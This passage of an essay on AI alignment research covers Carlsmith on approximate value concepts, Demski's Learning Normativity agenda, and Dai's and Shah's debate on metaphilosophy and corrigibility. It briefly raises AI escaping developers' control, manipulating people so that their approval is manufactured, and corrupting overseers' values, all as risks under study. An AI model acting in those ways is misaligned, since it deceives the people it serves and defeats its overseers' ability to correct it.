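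Many of the criteria that developers revise are much more like standards of proof than these examples suggest. People can check whether a program passes its tests, or whether a summary of a drug trial leaves out a side effect, and the analogy is fairly good for such criteria. For other criteria, Carlsmith argues that AIs don't have to do philosophy exactly right. An AI with a slightly different concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", could still be honest whenever it matters. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill people or escape from its developers' control, and an AI could ask if it was unsure about a harder case.

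Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. A highly capable AI might influence people in ways they can't follow, so it would have to apply the concept of manipulation correctly in cases they could not judge themselves. Asking them afterwards would not help much, because the manipulation might have produced their approval.

Mathematicians did not do well with disputes of this kind either, as Brouwer's quarrel with Hilbert showed.

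### Learning without perfect feedback

Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) proposes a research agenda that assumes no feedback is perfect at any level. By normativity he means, roughly, the difference between correct and incorrect behavior. His main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly even though adults make mistakes, no grammar book contains all the rules, and fluent speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence. They learn from all of these sources without treating any as the final authority. Mathematicians likewise correct rules, accepted theorems and expert judgments by checking them against each other.

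If developers can't write down the right values, they can have a system learn them from people. They then have to specify how it should learn, and if they are unsure about that too, the system has to learn how to learn, and so on. For example, a system might begin by taking instructions literally. Feedback might then teach it to consider why the speaker chose those words. Demski wants one learner that can accept corrections at every level and apply what it learns at one level to the others.

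He also wants people to be able to correct the system's reasoning as well as its answers. Mathematicians do this when they reject a bad proof of a true theorem, as they eventually did with Enriques's. The usual way of updating probabilities handles such corrections poorly. Suppose a system gives four hypotheses a probability of 25 percent each, and two of them are programs that begin with the same suspicious lines of code. If someone rules out one of these programs, the three remaining hypotheses rise to 33 percent each, so the other suspicious program becomes more credible, when most people would conclude that it should become less so.

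Developers could add a second component that learns to recognize bad reasoning in the first, but then nothing would correct the second. To avoid this, Demski sketched a system of quantilizers that revise themselves. Each time the system chooses an answer, it also chooses the scoring rule, range of safe answers and degree of caution for later choices. It continues until further rounds make no difference. It can settle at many end points, some of them bad, depending on where it starts.

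In their review, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman note that Demski himself found that this method falls short of his aims, because it does not fully let the system reinterpret feedback. They add that self-examining systems may not all reach the same conclusions. They also object that language has no single correct standard, since journalists and novelists, for example, follow different norms.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, discussing the agenda in his *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that people can give good feedback at very high levels. He thought people reasoning about abstract rules often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. The mathematical record mostly supports him. Abel's series and the hollow cube gave people definite problems to solve, while Hadamard and his critics exchanged letters about existence and barely changed their positions.

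Demski's idea of sharing lessons between levels is a partial answer, because people could comment on cases and the system could work out the general rule. But the system would then have to generalize correctly, which is the ability in question. Demski also said he was aiming for a method that nobody could describe how to improve, since anyone who could describe an improvement could tell the system, which would take it into account. This is a sensible aim, but such a method couldn't correct for mistakes people fail to notice, such as the gap in Enriques's first proof. Shah suspected that developers might not need to go so far, because an AI with a decent grasp of what it means to be helpful could be good enough without learning at every level.

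### Handing on reasoning that nobody fully understands

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, asks whether people understand their own philosophical reasoning well enough to hand it on to machines, a subject he calls metaphilosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as a slow, general method for questions that have no established method of their own, and calls it "the opposite of math". A proof settles a mathematical debate, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws, but a philosophical debate may remain unsettled after any number of rounds.

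Dai's contrast fits proofs better than it fits standards of proof. Mathematicians argued for years about whether to accept the law of excluded middle and whether to accept a calculation that no person could check, and both questions were partly philosophical. They revised their standards without a theory of how philosophical reasoning works, which suggests that people can do without one. But they could already reason philosophically and did not need to give that ability to anything else.

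Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both as a result. He thinks a machine might learn to evaluate arguments from people's verdicts, but it would have far fewer examples of people thinking of important new arguments, and it could not observe the changes in their minds at all. Klowden and Tao point out a similar gap in mathematics, where papers describe successful proofs but leave out most of the process that led to them, so machines have little to learn that process from.

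A commenter on Dai's post suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, then comparing them with each other and with human reasoning they had not trained on, which amounts to using independent checkers. Dai replied that all the models could fail on a class of problems that nobody had recognized yet and so nobody would test. Mathematicians who trusted the usual methods for infinite sums before Fourier's work on heat were in much the same position.

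Shah was more hopeful in a discussion with Dai in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). He wanted people to build a corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction from its overseers, and then use its help with the philosophy. Dai answered that working out how to do philosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI might be of little help unless people had made progress first. It might also accidentally corrupt its overseers' values just by asking them questions. Shah suggested that the AI could postpone questions that might be risky until it and its overseers had worked out which ones were. He thought AI might narrow the gap between technological and philosophical progress, because humans are barely capable of philosophy, which leaves more room for improvement there. He admitted that his intuitions about this were fragile.

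Dai complained in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) that almost nobody else was working on the problem. One commenter thought abstract reasoning goes wrong without regular contact with reality, and recommended building companies and institutions as a way to learn. Dai asked which philosophical questions that would clarify. Theorems and examples gave mathematicians contact with something outside their own opinions, but it is not obvious what would do the same for ethics.

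Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It argues that AI could make fast progress because philosophy needs no experiments, and that a machine could plausibly imitate whatever allows people to know philosophical truths. But imitation is difficult if part of the process is hidden, as Dai thinks it is. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes further, arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, once these AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Mathematicians can trust a proof they could never read because the kernel that checks it is simple enough for people to examine. Philosophers have no such checker, and an interview from Forethought raises the question of whether people could tell that an AI was better at philosophy than they are.
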